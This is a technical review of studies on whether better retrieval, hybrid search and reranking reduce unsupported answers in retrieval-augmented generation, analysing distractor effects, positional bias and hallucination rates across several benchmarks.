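Falcon-3-3B, a small model, was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". It answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though one of its passages had the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage mentioned the common belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but it made no false claim because it explicitly called this a misconception.

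Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and that a reranker made the top ones even more distracting. They explain that an irrelevant passage only reaches the top by resembling a relevant one, and this resemblance can also mislead the model that writes the answer. This is the clearest evidence that u₀ can rise when search improves. The models tested had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may be more reliable at declining to answer.

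Distractors can also raise u₁. Placing a hard distractor next to a passage with the right answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, while a weak distractor lowered it by only a point.

These losses have to be weighed against the relevant passages that better search adds. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*. With dense retrieval, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages, and the search methods that found the most relevant passages also returned the most distracting ones. With five passages in random order, reranking still raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 51.0% to 59.8% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 71.0% with an embedding model, so the gain in relevant passages outweighed the harm from distractors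 for accuracy. The researchers didn't count refusals separately, so the effect on unsupported answers could differ.

Newer models are still vulnerable to some distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant text to each question. On Musique, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, while a misleading passage that a language model had written for the question lowered it to 37.4%. The misleading passages lowered accuracy by about 21 points for gpt-oss-120b and about 13 for DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary search probably returns few passages this misleading, so these results are closer to a worst case. On SealQA, another question set, the same kind of passage lowered Gemini's score by less than 2 points.

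Tools such as search improved models' performance on clean inputs but reduced it on distracting ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on what their tools return and carry an early mistake into later steps.

### How many distractors it takes

A reranker may remove most distractors but leave a few. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested whether a few matter by filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that contained the answer and a varying mix of distractors. Hard distractors were passages that BM25 had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. The first 10% of them usually caused a disproportionate share of the loss in accuracy, including 58% of it with Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions.

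The researchers explain this with the attention mechanism, which divides a fixed total of attention among all the words in the prompt. If a share p of the distractors is hard, the passage with the answer receives roughly

attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) × a + p × b + c)

Here a is the attention the distractors would receive if all were easy, b is the attention they would receive if all were hard, and c is the attention on the rest of the prompt, each relative to the attention on the passage with the answer. Hard distractors resemble that passage, so b is much larger than a.

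For example, suppose b is 30 times a, and both are large enough for the other terms to be negligible. Replacing 10% of the easy distractors with hard ones cuts attention on the right passage to 26% of its original level. Replacing 50% cuts it to 6%, and replacing all of them cuts it to 3%. The same relationship applies in reverse to filtering, so removing half of the hard distractors from a prompt full of them barely helps. In the experiments, filtering improved accuracy mainly by making the prompt shorter, and removing hard distractors gave a large benefit only when almost none were left.

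This suggests that a reranker that removes most of the distractors may still leave much of the problem. However, the tests used three open models, and the longest prompts held around a thousand passages. A typical RAG prompt holds five or ten, so the result applies more directly to agents that collect text over many searches.

### Position in the prompt

The order of passages in the prompt once seemed very important. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues reported that models used information at the beginning and end of a prompt better than information in the middle. Moving the document containing the answer to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points. If that still held, a reranker would help by moving the best passage to the top, even if the prompt contained the same passages.

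Cuconasu and colleagues found a much smaller effect of passage position in 2025. With one relevant passage among five and only weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the relevant passage appeared. Hard distractors also did more harm at the beginning or end. With real search results, the effect nearly disappeared. After reranking, the model scored 71.0% with the top five passages in random order and 71.7% with the highest-ranked ones in the positions that worked best for it, and no ordering did significantly better than shuffling. The researchers explain that relevant and distracting passages both tend to rank highly, so putting the top-ranked passages in the best positions favours both.

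Position matters even less for the larger models of 2026. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) placed the right document at five positions among 20. GPT-5.2's accuracy on English questions varied by only 2.1 points, compared with 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Accuracy varied less across positions when models reasoned, probably because reasoning helped them compare conflicting documents and pick out the relevant one. The other 19 documents were random, which made the test easier than answering from real search results, so position might matter more with harder distractors.

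With a capable model, a reranker that only reorders the passages in the prompt is therefore unlikely to reduce unsupported answers much. Reranking is more likely to help when it changes which passages the model receives.

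## Two direct tests of hybrid retrieval against unsupported answers

Mala, Gezici and Giannotti have tested twice whether hybrid retrieval reduces unsupported answers. In their 2025 study, the hallucination rate averaged 9% with a hybrid retriever, compared with 21% with BM25 and 29% with a dense retriever. In their larger 2026 study, the best search system was a hybrid with a reranker, but the hallucination rate was higher with the hybrid than with a plain dense retriever for all three models and both sets of questions. The 2026 result deserves more weight, but neither study isolates the effect of combining retrievers.

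### HaluBench

Both studies use HaluBench, a benchmark of about 15,000 samples that Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, released for testing programs that detect hallucinations. Each sample has a question, a passage, an answer, and a label stating whether the passage supports the answer. The samples come from six older datasets:

- HaluEval has general-knowledge questions. *HaluEval* (2023) describes how ChatGPT wrote the unsupported answers and a filter kept the difficult ones.
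- DROP has questions that require counting or comparing things in a passage.
- RAGTruth supplies the human-marked answers mentioned earlier.
- FinanceBench has questions about company accounts. One asks for PepsiCo's 2018 revenue divided by its average fixed assets.
- PubMedQA has research questions, such as whether variable blood pressure in childhood is associated with hypertension in adults.
- CovidQA has questions about COVID-19, such as what kind of test can diagnose it.

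Some unsupported answers are hard to spot. One DROP passage describes a football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is "Which team scored the longest field goal kick of the game?", and the supplied answer is the Rams.

To turn this into a test of RAG, Mala and colleagues have a retriever search for each question's passage among the others and a language model write a new answer. The football question names neither the teams nor the game, because its writer assumed the reader would have the passage at hand. Any report of a football game matches it about equally well, so no search method can reliably find the right one. If the model accurately reads the wrong report, its answer will disagree with the answer key even though the retrieved passages support it. Neither study has a separate label for this, and a grader might well count it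 as a hallucination.

Many of the supplied answers are also deliberately wrong, so they can't serve as an answer key. The 2025 study gives separate results for 125 questions with such answers and calls these questions hallucinated samples. But the label describes the supplied answer, which the test discards, so there is no clear reason why these questions should be more likely to make a new model hallucinate.

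### The 2025 study

The 2025 study compared BM25 with a dense retriever from the Sentence Transformers family and with a hybrid of the two. The hybrid expanded the query with related words, then merged the two ranked lists using RRF with weights that depended on the query.

On the full benchmark, MAP over the top three passages was 0.724 for BM25, 0.768 for the dense retriever and 0.897 for the hybrid. NDCG over the top three was 0.732, 0.783 and 0.915. Since each HaluBench question has only one relevant passage, these scores also reveal roughly how often each search found it. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of questions whose passage came first, second and third. Then

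MAP = p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3

NDCG = p₁ + 0.63 p₂ + 0.5 p₃

The share of questions with the passage anywhere in the top three is p₁ + p₂ + p₃. It exceeds MAP by 0.5 p₂ + 0.67 p₃, which is about 3.9 times the difference between NDCG and MAP. So

recall@3 ≈ MAP + 3.9 × (NDCG − MAP)

The hybrid retriever found the right passage for about 97% of questions, compared with about 83% for the dense retriever and 76% for BM25.

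Meta's Llama-3-8B then answered 300 questions, about 50 from each source, with each of the three retrievers. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct, unsupported and declined answers, in that order.

| Source | BM25 | Dense | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 56 / 22 / 22 | 64 / 22 / 14 | 92 / 6 / 2 |
| DROP | 31 / 49 / 20 | 49 / 39 / 12 | 78 / 14 / 8 |
| RAGTruth | 68 / 12 / 20 | 76 / 10 / 14 | 88 / 4 / 8 |
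| PubMedQA | 60 / 16 / 24 | 66 / 20 / 14 | 92 / 4 / 4 |
| CovidQA | 30 / 20 / 50 | 14 / 58 / 28 | 70 / 22 / 8 |
| FinanceBench | 8 / 8 / 84 | 26 / 24 / 50 | 63 / 6 / 32 |
| Unweighted mean | 42 / 21 / 37 | 49 / 29 / 22 | 80 / 9 / 10 |

With hybrid retrieval, the model declined fewer questions and also gave fewer unsupported answers. About 10% of its answers were unsupported with the hybrid, compared with 33% with BM25 and 37% with the dense retriever. The one exception was CovidQA, where the hybrid's hallucination rate was higher than BM25's by a single answer. BM25's rate was low there because the model declined half the questions.

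The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. The table's percentages correspond to 28 unsupported answers with the hybrid and 63 with BM25, a difference of about four standard errors. The study's design is a bigger concern.

Unlike the single retrievers, the hybrid expanded the query, merged the lists, and adjusted the weights for each query. Any of these could have produced the gain, and there are no results with one of them removed.

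The weights may have been faulty. The lexical retriever's weight is based on word rarity, and the dense retriever's weight is 1 minus that. The paper states no upper bound on the lexical weight, and a rare word can have an inverse document frequency of 9. If the lexical weight went above 1, the dense retriever's weight would be negative, and a passage would lose points for ranking high on the dense retriever's list.

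Only one annotator labelled the answers, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed. Descriptions of the sample are also inconsistent. The DROP percentages fit 49 questions better than 50, and the hybrid's FinanceBench percentages add up to nearly 101%.

The model also chose its words partly at random, at a temperature of 0.8. *HalluLens* (2025) cites a study in which hallucination rose from 26% to 34% when models sampled from the more likely next words instead of always choosing the most likely one. Sampling probably raised the rates for all three retrievers, so it is unlikely to explain the hybrid's lead, but a second run could give somewhat different numbers.

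Better retrieval also seems too small a change to explain the whole gain. The hybrid put the right passage in the top three for about 14 percentage points more of the questions than the dense retriever did, but correct answers rose by 31 points. Even if every newly found passage had led to a correct answer, that would account for less than half of the increase. The mismatch may arise because the retrieval scores cover the full benchmark, while the answers come from a sample with equal numbers from each source. The hybrid may have helped most on sources that make up little of the full benchmark. Grading could also have contributed.

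### Better search in the 2026 study

The later study, by Mala and colleagues, is an accepted manuscript dated 2026 in a university repository, not the published version. They tested five retrievers, several ways of merging them and a reranker, and added HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The two datasets are related, because HaluEval takes its question-answering samples from HotpotQA (*aiXamine*, 2025).

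The table gives NDCG over the top three passages for about 90,000 questions from HotpotQA and 14,000 from HaluBench. The hybrids combine SPLADE, the learned lexical retriever, with MPNet on HotpotQA and MPNetQA on HaluBench.

| Search method | HotpotQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.330 | 0.832 |
| SPLADE | 0.349 | 0.838 |
| Contriever (dense) | 0.258 | 0.757 |
| MPNet (dense) | 0.258 | 0.778 |
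| MPNetQA (dense, trained on questions) | 0.215 | 0.789 |
| Hybrid, plain RRF | 0.323 | not reported |
| Hybrid, CombMNZ | 0.328 | not reported |
| Hybrid, linear interpolation | 0.350 | 0.844 |
| Hybrid, linear interpolation and reranker | 0.363 | 0.854 |

Both lexical retrievers beat all three dense ones, which are several years old. On HotpotQA, plain RRF scored below SPLADE alone. Chauhan and Agarwal found the same pattern when one retriever was much weaker than the other, although their weaker retriever was BM25.

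Weighted RRF did worst, and Mala and colleagues left it out of their results table. They tried two versions, one that set the weights much as the 2025 hybrid had and one that used a classifier to give the dense retriever more weight on questions needing several facts. Nearly all HotpotQA questions need several facts, and the dense retriever was the weaker one, so the classifier probably shifted weight in the wrong direction.

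The team also tried query expansion, adding synonyms, antonyms and broader terms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. This brought only marginal gains and sometimes lowered precision, partly because many words have several meanings, so they dropped it from the final system. Neither of the features that distinguished the 2025 hybrid from a plain merger therefore proved useful in 2026, which makes the 2025 hybrid's large lead harder to explain.

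Linear interpolation worked best with a weight of 0.7 for SPLADE, but it beat SPLADE alone by less than 0.001 on HotpotQA, a difference that is statistically significant only because there are 90,000 questions. The team tuned the weight on the same questions used for the reported results, which slightly favours interpolation. The reranker added more, about 0.013 on HotpotQA and 0.010 on HaluBench.

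Some of the reranker's gain may come from reordering alone. One HotpotQA question is "Iqaluit Airport and Canadian North are based out of what country?" SPLADE's top three passages were, in order, a sentence placing the airport in Canada, a sentence about the city of Iqaluit, and a sentence placing the airline's headquarters in Canada. The hybrid with the reranker returned the same three sentences but moved the airline sentence up to second. If the airport and airline sentences are the relevant ones, this reordering raises NDCG from 0.92 to 1.

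MPNet did worse on this question. Its top three results included "its main base is edmonton airport", a sentence that doesn't name the airline. As in the typhoon example, splitting had separated a fact from its subject.

In the team's timings, running SPLADE, MPNet, the merger and the reranker took about 175 milliseconds per HotpotQA query, compared with 29 for Contriever. SPLADE accounted for most of the 175 milliseconds.

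### More answers and more unsupported answers

To test answers, Mala and colleagues compared their best search system, the hybrid with linear interpolation and the reranker, with Contriever. Three small open models answered 1,200 questions from each dataset: Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The prompt told them to reason in steps, check whether the passages were sufficient, and decline if they weren't. This time the models did not sample words at random.

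Each cell lists the Contriever result first and the hybrid result second. Adjusted accuracy counts only the questions the model attempted.

| Model and dataset | Correct | Unsupported | Declined | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HaluBench | 42.09% → 46.13% | 27.19% → 35.69% | 30.72% → 18.18% | 60.75% → 56.38% |
| Llama, HaluBench | 35.92% → 39.53% | 26.90% → 31.20% | 37.18% → 29.27% | 57.18% → 55.89% |
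| Gemma, HaluBench | 7.76% → 5.21% | 6.58% → 7.65% | 85.67% → 87.14% | 54.12% → 40.52% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 37.78% → 49.25% | 9.34% → 16.00% | 52.88% → 34.75% | 80.18% → 75.48% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 37.92% → 46.29% | 13.42% → 16.68% | 48.67% → 37.03% | 73.86% → 73.51% |
| Gemma, HotpotQA | 0.33% → 9.05% | 0.42% → 30.82% | 99.25% → 60.13% | 44.44% → 22.69% |

In all six comparisons, the hallucination rate rose and adjusted accuracy fell. For Qwen and Llama, the share of correct answers also rose, and both increases came mainly from the models declining to answer less often. With Llama on HotpotQA, adjusted accuracy barely changed, so the higher hallucination rate there mostly reflects more frequent answering. Qwen also answered more often, but its answers became less reliable.

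Qwen's increases are much too large to be sampling error. Llama's are a little over two standard errors on each dataset, so they are less certain. Gemma's increase on HaluBench could easily be chance.

Gemma's results on HotpotQA are the most extreme. With Contriever, it attempted only about nine of the 1,200 questions and declined the rest. With the hybrid, it attempted two in five and got more than three quarters of those wrong. The prompt told it to decline whenever the passages were insufficient, but its high refusal rate had depended on poor search results. Few people would choose such a small model, released in 2024, for this job today, but its results show that a low hallucination rate measured with one search system may not carry over to another.

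Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers, and two people checked a random subset (120 answers for HaluBench). They agreed with about 95% of the labels, but they marked each label as right or wrong instead of assigning their own. In the TREC evaluation, people agreed with a model more often when they could see its grade first, so 95% is probably too high an estimate of independent agreement.

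The judge also refused to label about 2% of the HaluBench answers, mostly ones about COVID-19. In a few other cases it returned labels that weren't among its options, such as "Incorrect", and the team discarded those answers. If some of them were wrong, the hallucination rates are slightly too low. These gaps are too small to explain Qwen's increases.

### What the added answers were worth

The change in each rate gives a rough idea of how good the additional answers were. Let ΔC be the rise in correct answers and ΔU the rise in unsupported ones, both in percentage points. The net share of added answers that were unsupported is then

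ΔU / (ΔC + ΔU)

For Qwen on HaluBench, ΔC is 4.04 and ΔU is 8.50, so the share is 8.50 / 12.54, or about 68%. On HotpotQA, the share is 6.66 / 18.13, or about 37%.

| Model and dataset | Added correct (points) | Added unsupported (points) | Net share unsupported | Share unsupported with Contriever | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HaluBench | 4.0 | 8.5 | 68% | 39% | 0.5 |
| Llama, HaluBench | 3.6 | 4.3 | 54% | 43% | 0.8 |
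| Qwen, HotpotQA | 11.5 | 6.7 | 37% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 8.4 | 3.3 | 28% | 26% | 2.6 |
| Gemma, HotpotQA | 8.7 | 30.4 | 78% | 56% | 0.3 |

The table leaves out Gemma on HaluBench because it answered fewer questions with the hybrid. In every other case, the added answers were less reliable than those the model already gave with Contriever. This could plausibly happen even if the search improved, because the questions a model declines at first are likely to be the hard ones.

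These shares assume that every question the model answered with Contriever got the same kind of answer with the hybrid. In practice, some unsupported answers probably became correct and some correct ones became unsupported. For Qwen on HaluBench, if better passages corrected 4 points' worth of the old unsupported answers, then practically all the newly attempted questions got unsupported answers. If instead 8.5 points' worth of the old correct answers became unsupported, then all the newly attempted questions were answered correctly. Both extremes are unlikely, but the overall rates are consistent with either. The team has published its labelled answers, so someone could find out how many changed by comparing the two systems question by question.

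The last column gives the penalty for an unsupported answer at which the change in search neither gains nor loses points, if a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0. It uses only the totals, so it doesn't depend on the assumption. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the hybrid is better if the penalty is below 1.7 points. With Qwen on HaluBench, it is better only if the penalty is below half a point. At the penalty of 4 that do Rosario and colleagues use, Contriever scores higher in every row.

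### Where the increases came from

The increases varied across the six sources. This table gives the hallucination rates for the two larger models, based on about 200 questions per source.

| Source | Qwen, Contriever | Qwen, hybrid | Llama, Contriever | Llama, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 29.5% | 32.5% | 25.0% | 28.5% |
| DROP | 35.5% | 60.5% | 27.5% | 40.5% |
| RAGTruth | 8.5% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
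| PubMedQA | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| CovidQA | 36.0% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 37.2% |
| FinanceBench | 18.5% | 36.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |

DROP and FinanceBench together account for about five sixths of Qwen's overall increase. On DROP, Qwen declined to answer 43.5% of the questions with Contriever and 15% with hybrid retrieval. Its correct answers rose by 3.5 points and its unsupported answers by 25.

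There are at least two possible reasons. Questions in both sources often require a calculation or a comparison, and a small model may find the right numbers but work out the wrong answer. In that case, a more capable model would probably gain more from the same passages. Alternatively, the hybrid may have returned convincing passages about the wrong thing, such as a report of a different football game. This would be a problem for larger models too, though the benchmark partly creates it. Retrieval scores for each source would help tell these explanations apart.

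Qwen's rate stayed the same on PubMedQA. It fell slightly on RAGTruth, but the difference is about two answers, which is not good evidence of an improvement. Llama's rate rose on all six sources. Gemma's rate fell on FinanceBench, PubMedQA and CovidQA, but Gemma declined to answer about nine in ten of those questions with either search system.

Hybrid retrieval sometimes made answers more reliable even though the hallucination rate rose. On FinanceBench, Llama's correct answers doubled from 14.5% to 29.2%, while its unsupported answers rose from 35.0% to 38.7%. Its adjusted accuracy rose from 29% to 43%. Both larger models also had higher adjusted accuracy on CovidQA with the hybrid. In these cases, the hybrid was better for someone who would check the answers anyway, although more answers contained errors.

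### Why the two studies disagree

The size of the retrieval gain explains some of the disagreement. By the formula given earlier, Contriever put the right passage in the top three for about 78% of HaluBench questions in 2026, and the hybrid with the reranker did so for about 87%. The 2025 hybrid reached about 97%, so the model using it had fewer chances to answer from the wrong passage.

But the absolute results also differ, by more than a change of retriever should cause. With the hybrid, Llama-3-8B answered 80% of the HaluBench questions correctly in 2025, while the slightly newer Llama 3.1 of the same size answered 40% correctly in 2026. On DROP, the figures were 78% and 18%. Even BM25's MAP rose from 0.724 to 0.823, though there is little in the method to change. For the 2026 test, the team had cleaned the data, drawn a larger sample, replaced a human annotator with a model judge, and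 rewritten the prompt. Any of these changes could have affected the results.

The 2026 study is stronger in most respects, with four times as many HaluBench questions, a second dataset, three models and published labels. It also comes from the researchers who produced the earlier result and would have known best how to reproduce it. However, all its models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Mala and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently. The GPT-5 results described earlier offer some support for this, because GPT-5 gave wrong answers slightly less often when retrieval succeeded.

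The comparison with Contriever also can't separate the effects of merging and reranking, because the hybrid system differs from Contriever in three ways. It uses SPLADE, it merges SPLADE's results with those of a dense retriever other than Contriever, and it reranks the merged list. The retrieval scores indicate how much each step improved the search.

| Step | Gain in NDCG, HotpotQA | Gain in NDCG, HaluBench |
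|---|---|---|
| Replacing Contriever with SPLADE | 0.091 | 0.081 |
| Merging in a dense retriever | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Reranking | 0.013 | 0.010 |

More than four fifths of the improvement came from replacing a weak dense retriever with a strong lexical one, so the study is better evidence about improving search in general than about hybrid retrieval. We also can't tell from these scores which step caused the extra unsupported answers. Reranking improved NDCG only a little, but it could still have had a large effect on the answers if it moved distracting passages to the top, as Amiraz and colleagues found rerankers do. The team would have needed to generate answers with SPLADE alone, with SPLADE and the reranker, and with the hybrid before reranking to separate these effects.

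In Mala and colleagues' answer tables, the system with the best retrieval scores had the higher hallucination rate in every overall comparison. This is evidence against their conclusion that good retrieval and effective fusion are "essential for reducing hallucinations". In their discussion of the results, which is closer to the data, they describe a trade-off in which hybrid retrieval improves accuracy for the larger models but usually brings more hallucination and fewer refusals.

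In an October 2025 survey, Li and colleagues repeat the first study's result in general terms, stating that hybrid retrieval reduces hallucinations more than purely lexical or purely dense retrieval. The survey's revised text credits this claim to a different paper, by Arivazhagan and colleagues. Readers who relied on the claim would not expect the increases that the 2026 study found.

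## Controlled comparisons of retrieval components

In Mala and colleagues' 2026 study, the hybrid system differed from the dense retriever in three ways, so it is unclear which difference changed the answers. A controlled comparison changes one component and keeps the corpus, questions, prompt and model the same. In the controlled comparisons that have scored answers, adding hybrid retrieval or a reranker usually changed faithfulness by 0.02 or less, and most of the changes were increases.

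### Changing one component

Bal and Puhan compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions, using 40,181 passages from PubMed. Each method passed ten passages to GPT-4o-mini. The hybrid merged BM25 and dense results using RRF with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The reranker rescored the top 30 dense results and kept ten, so the study didn't test a reranker on top of a hybrid.

The other two methods were multi-query expansion, which also searches with three model-written rewordings of the question, and maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which avoids passages that resemble ones already chosen. In the table, precision is the judged relevance of the passages, and recall is how much of the needed information they contain.

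| Search method | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 (0.875–0.918) |
| Hybrid | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 (0.870–0.914) |
| Dense with reranker | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 (0.879–0.922) |
| Multi-query expansion | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 (0.876–0.917) |
| MMR | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 (0.871–0.913) |

The difference between two of these faithfulness scores has a margin of error of about 0.03. About a tenth of the claims failed the check with dense retrieval, so the hybrid could have cut failures by up to a quarter undetected, but probably not by more.

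Faithfulness also stayed within half a point of the dense baseline when multi-query expansion lowered precision by 14 points and when MMR lowered recall by 11. If a clear drop in search quality doesn't affect the score, a modest improvement probably won't, so the result reflects the prompt and the scoring as much as it reflects hybrid retrieval.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* also tests changes to a basic pipeline one at a time. It measures faithfulness with the RAGAS score, which is stricter than the DeepEval score that Bal and Puhan used.

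| Change to the baseline | NDCG, top ten | Faithfulness | Extra time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid search | +0.037 | +0.01 | 40 ms |
| Cross-encoder reranker | +0.084 | +0.02 | 180 ms |
| Opening words of the document added to each passage | +0.062 | +0.01 | 15 ms |
| MMR switched off | +0.046 | 0.00 | −10 ms |
| Searching with a model's draft answer (HyDE) | +0.026 | +0.01 | 320 ms |
| Agentic loop, three rounds | −0.015 | +0.05 | 8,200 ms |

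The reranker improved the search more than any other change but raised faithfulness by only 0.02. The paper gives no margins of error for the faithfulness column, but they must be wide. In a separate check of 50 answers, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.24. If scores vary as much in the main test of 56 questions, each average has a margin of error of about 0.06. The hybrid row is also hard to interpret because the paper describes the baseline as using dense retrieval but lists a hybrid setting for it.

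In a separate estimate from the same study, averaged over many pipelines, the hybrid improved faithfulness by 0.018. Neither the retriever nor the reranker was among the stages with a statistically significant effect.

The third comparison comes from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) tests five versions of a system that searches the facility's logbooks, maintenance requests and technical documents. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers to 50 questions, and Claude models judged them. Before the test, a model had listed the essential facts each answer should contain.

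| System | Essential facts included | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63.8% | 11.2% |
| Hybrid | 65.5% | 9.4% |
| Hybrid with corrective loop | 66.1% | 7.9% |
| Hybrid with knowledge graph | 69.1% | 11.3% |
| Hybrid with both | 70.3% | 8.7% |

The hybrid's rate of unsupported claims was 1.7 percentage points lower than BM25's, with a 95% interval from 8.5 points lower to 4.3 points higher. No difference in the table remained significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. If the true difference is 1.7 points, it would take roughly 700 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

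The questions also favoured BM25. A model wrote each one from a document in the corpus, and BM25 usually ranked that document at or near the top. Staff who ask questions without the document in front of them are likely to use different words from those in the document, so a hybrid might help them more than it did here.

Adding the knowledge graph, which links faults to components and past repairs, to the hybrid raised the share of essential facts included in answers by 3.6 points and the share of unsupported claims by 1.9 points. Both differences could be due to chance, but they match the pattern in earlier sections, where finding more evidence made answers more complete without making unsupported content less common.

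The estimated effects of adding the second retriever therefore range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.8. Averaging them makes little sense because they use different scores and the facility's baseline was BM25 instead of a dense retriever. The estimates are consistent with a small benefit or with none.

### How the prompt changes the result

Bal and Puhan suggest that faithfulness stayed level because of their prompt, which instructed the model to base its answer only on the retrieved documents, cite each claim, and reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents fell short. A model that follows these instructions will decline to answer after a failed search, and a refusal contains no claims that the passages could contradict. The rate of unsupported answers when context is insufficient (u₀) is then close to zero, so better search would mainly turn refusals into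 answers.

This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because Bal and Puhan didn't run the test without the instruction or report how often the model declined. DeepEval also checks only for contradictions, so an invented detail could pass. That alone could keep the scores high for every search method.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* has more direct evidence that the prompt matters. It compares a short prompt, with instructions to answer in a single concise sentence based on the context, and a long prompt, with instructions to cite a passage for each claim and to say so if the context is insufficient. On the same questions with a corpus of 100,000 documents, the long prompt raised faithfulness by 0.16 to 0.18 in three systems. That is around ten times the measured effect of adding a hybrid retriever or a reranker.

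Answer length accounts for part of the increase. Adjusting for length reduced the gain in one system from 0.16 to 0.11, which is still several times larger than the effect of either search component.

The difference in prompts also distorts the paper's main comparison of finished systems. The Standard system combines hybrid retrieval with a reranker and answers once, while the Balanced system gives the model more context and checks its draft in up to three rounds. Standard scored 0.739 for faithfulness and Balanced scored 0.911, but each used its own prompt. When the same model answered from each system's retrieved passages using the same prompt, the scores were 0.758 and 0.765.

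A small side test suggests that when the search fails, the model is less likely to decline a question under the short prompt than under a strict one. The team asked 17 general-knowledge questions against a corpus of passages about AI, which mostly didn't contain the answers. The model declined 11 of them under the strict default prompt of another toolkit, FlashRAG, and none under the short prompt. With the short prompt, it got about a third right, apparently from memory, so those answers were correct but unsupported by the passages.

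In the tests of single components, which used the short prompt, hybrid retrieval gained only 0.01 and reranking only 0.02. These gains are small given that better search should help most when a model rarely declines to answer. One reason may be that the team had added the passages containing the answers to the corpus, so even the basic search often found enough information.

### When reranking helps and when it harms

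In *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026), reranking raised faithfulness by 0.08 and 0.11 on one corpus but lowered it on the other because the reranker promoted passages from the wrong year or document version. Like the outdated Wikipedia passages described earlier, these passages were as relevant to the topic as the right ones. Companies with many versions of the same policy or manual are likely to have this problem, and filtering by date or version before reranking might avoid it.

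The choice of reranker also matters. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* compared 19 reranking setups on the same retrieval questions. Without reranking, NDCG was 0.454. Eleven setups raised it, the best to 0.496, and eight lowered it, the worst to 0.337. The best setup used a small cross-encoder published in 2019, which outperformed four recent rerankers. The paper suggests that the newer models may be better suited to web queries than to the specialised subjects in this test.

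These differences are noisy. The 2019 cross-encoder scored 0.496 in one experiment and 0.476 in another, and a larger reranker scored 0.470 and 0.442. With only 93 queries, many of the gains and losses are no larger than the gap between two runs of the same model. The four setups that lowered NDCG by 0.06 or more probably did harm the ranking. The team didn't score answers in these tests.

At the X-ray facility, the reranker was the only component with a statistically reliable effect. When Sainju and colleagues replaced it with a language model that scored relevance, the share of essential facts in the answers fell by 32.8% (95% interval 19.1 to 47.4). This is strong evidence that their system needs its reranker to give complete answers. However, they didn't compare the reranker with the plain merged ranking, and if the language model scored passages badly, the drop exaggerates what the reranker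 adds. The share of essential facts measures how complete the answers are, not whether the retrieved passages support them.

A comparison of two hybrid systems on large corpora found that the heavier one did not clearly improve how well answers were supported. The lighter system had no neural reranker, while the heavier one had a large reranker and searched with three drafted answers. The table shows faithfulness on three sets of questions, with 27 to 56 answers in each comparison.

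| Questions and corpus size | Hybrid without reranker | Hybrid with reranker and drafted answers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100,000 | 0.741 | 0.745 |
| Musique, 100,000 | 0.580 | 0.592 |
| SQuAD, 100,000 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| HotpotQA, 200,000 | 0.819 | 0.736 |
| Musique, 200,000 | 0.620 | 0.543 |
| SQuAD, 200,000 | 0.770 | 0.732 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant, and their direction changes with corpus size. The heavier system took one to two and a half minutes per question, while the lighter one took five to ten seconds. The systems also gave BM25 different weights, so the test doesn't isolate the reranker's effect. It does suggest that a slower, more elaborate search doesn't necessarily produce better-supported answers.

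### Many pipelines at once

Testing one change at a time can't reveal whether its effect depends on the rest of the system. For that reason, most of *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* uses a factorial design, in which many components vary together. The pipeline had eight stages with two to five options each:

- the embedding model
- how to split documents
- what to add to each passage before indexing
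- dense or hybrid retrieval
- how to reword the query
- whether and how to rerank
- whether to compress the passages
- whether to check the passages or the draft answer

Combining the options at each stage gives 30,720 possible pipelines. The team used an algorithm to choose the 242 that would allow the most precise estimates, and ran 167 of them on 93 retrieval queries. For faithfulness, it analysed 122 pipelines on 56 questions. Because every option appears in many pipelines, researchers can estimate each option's effect by averaging over the other stages.

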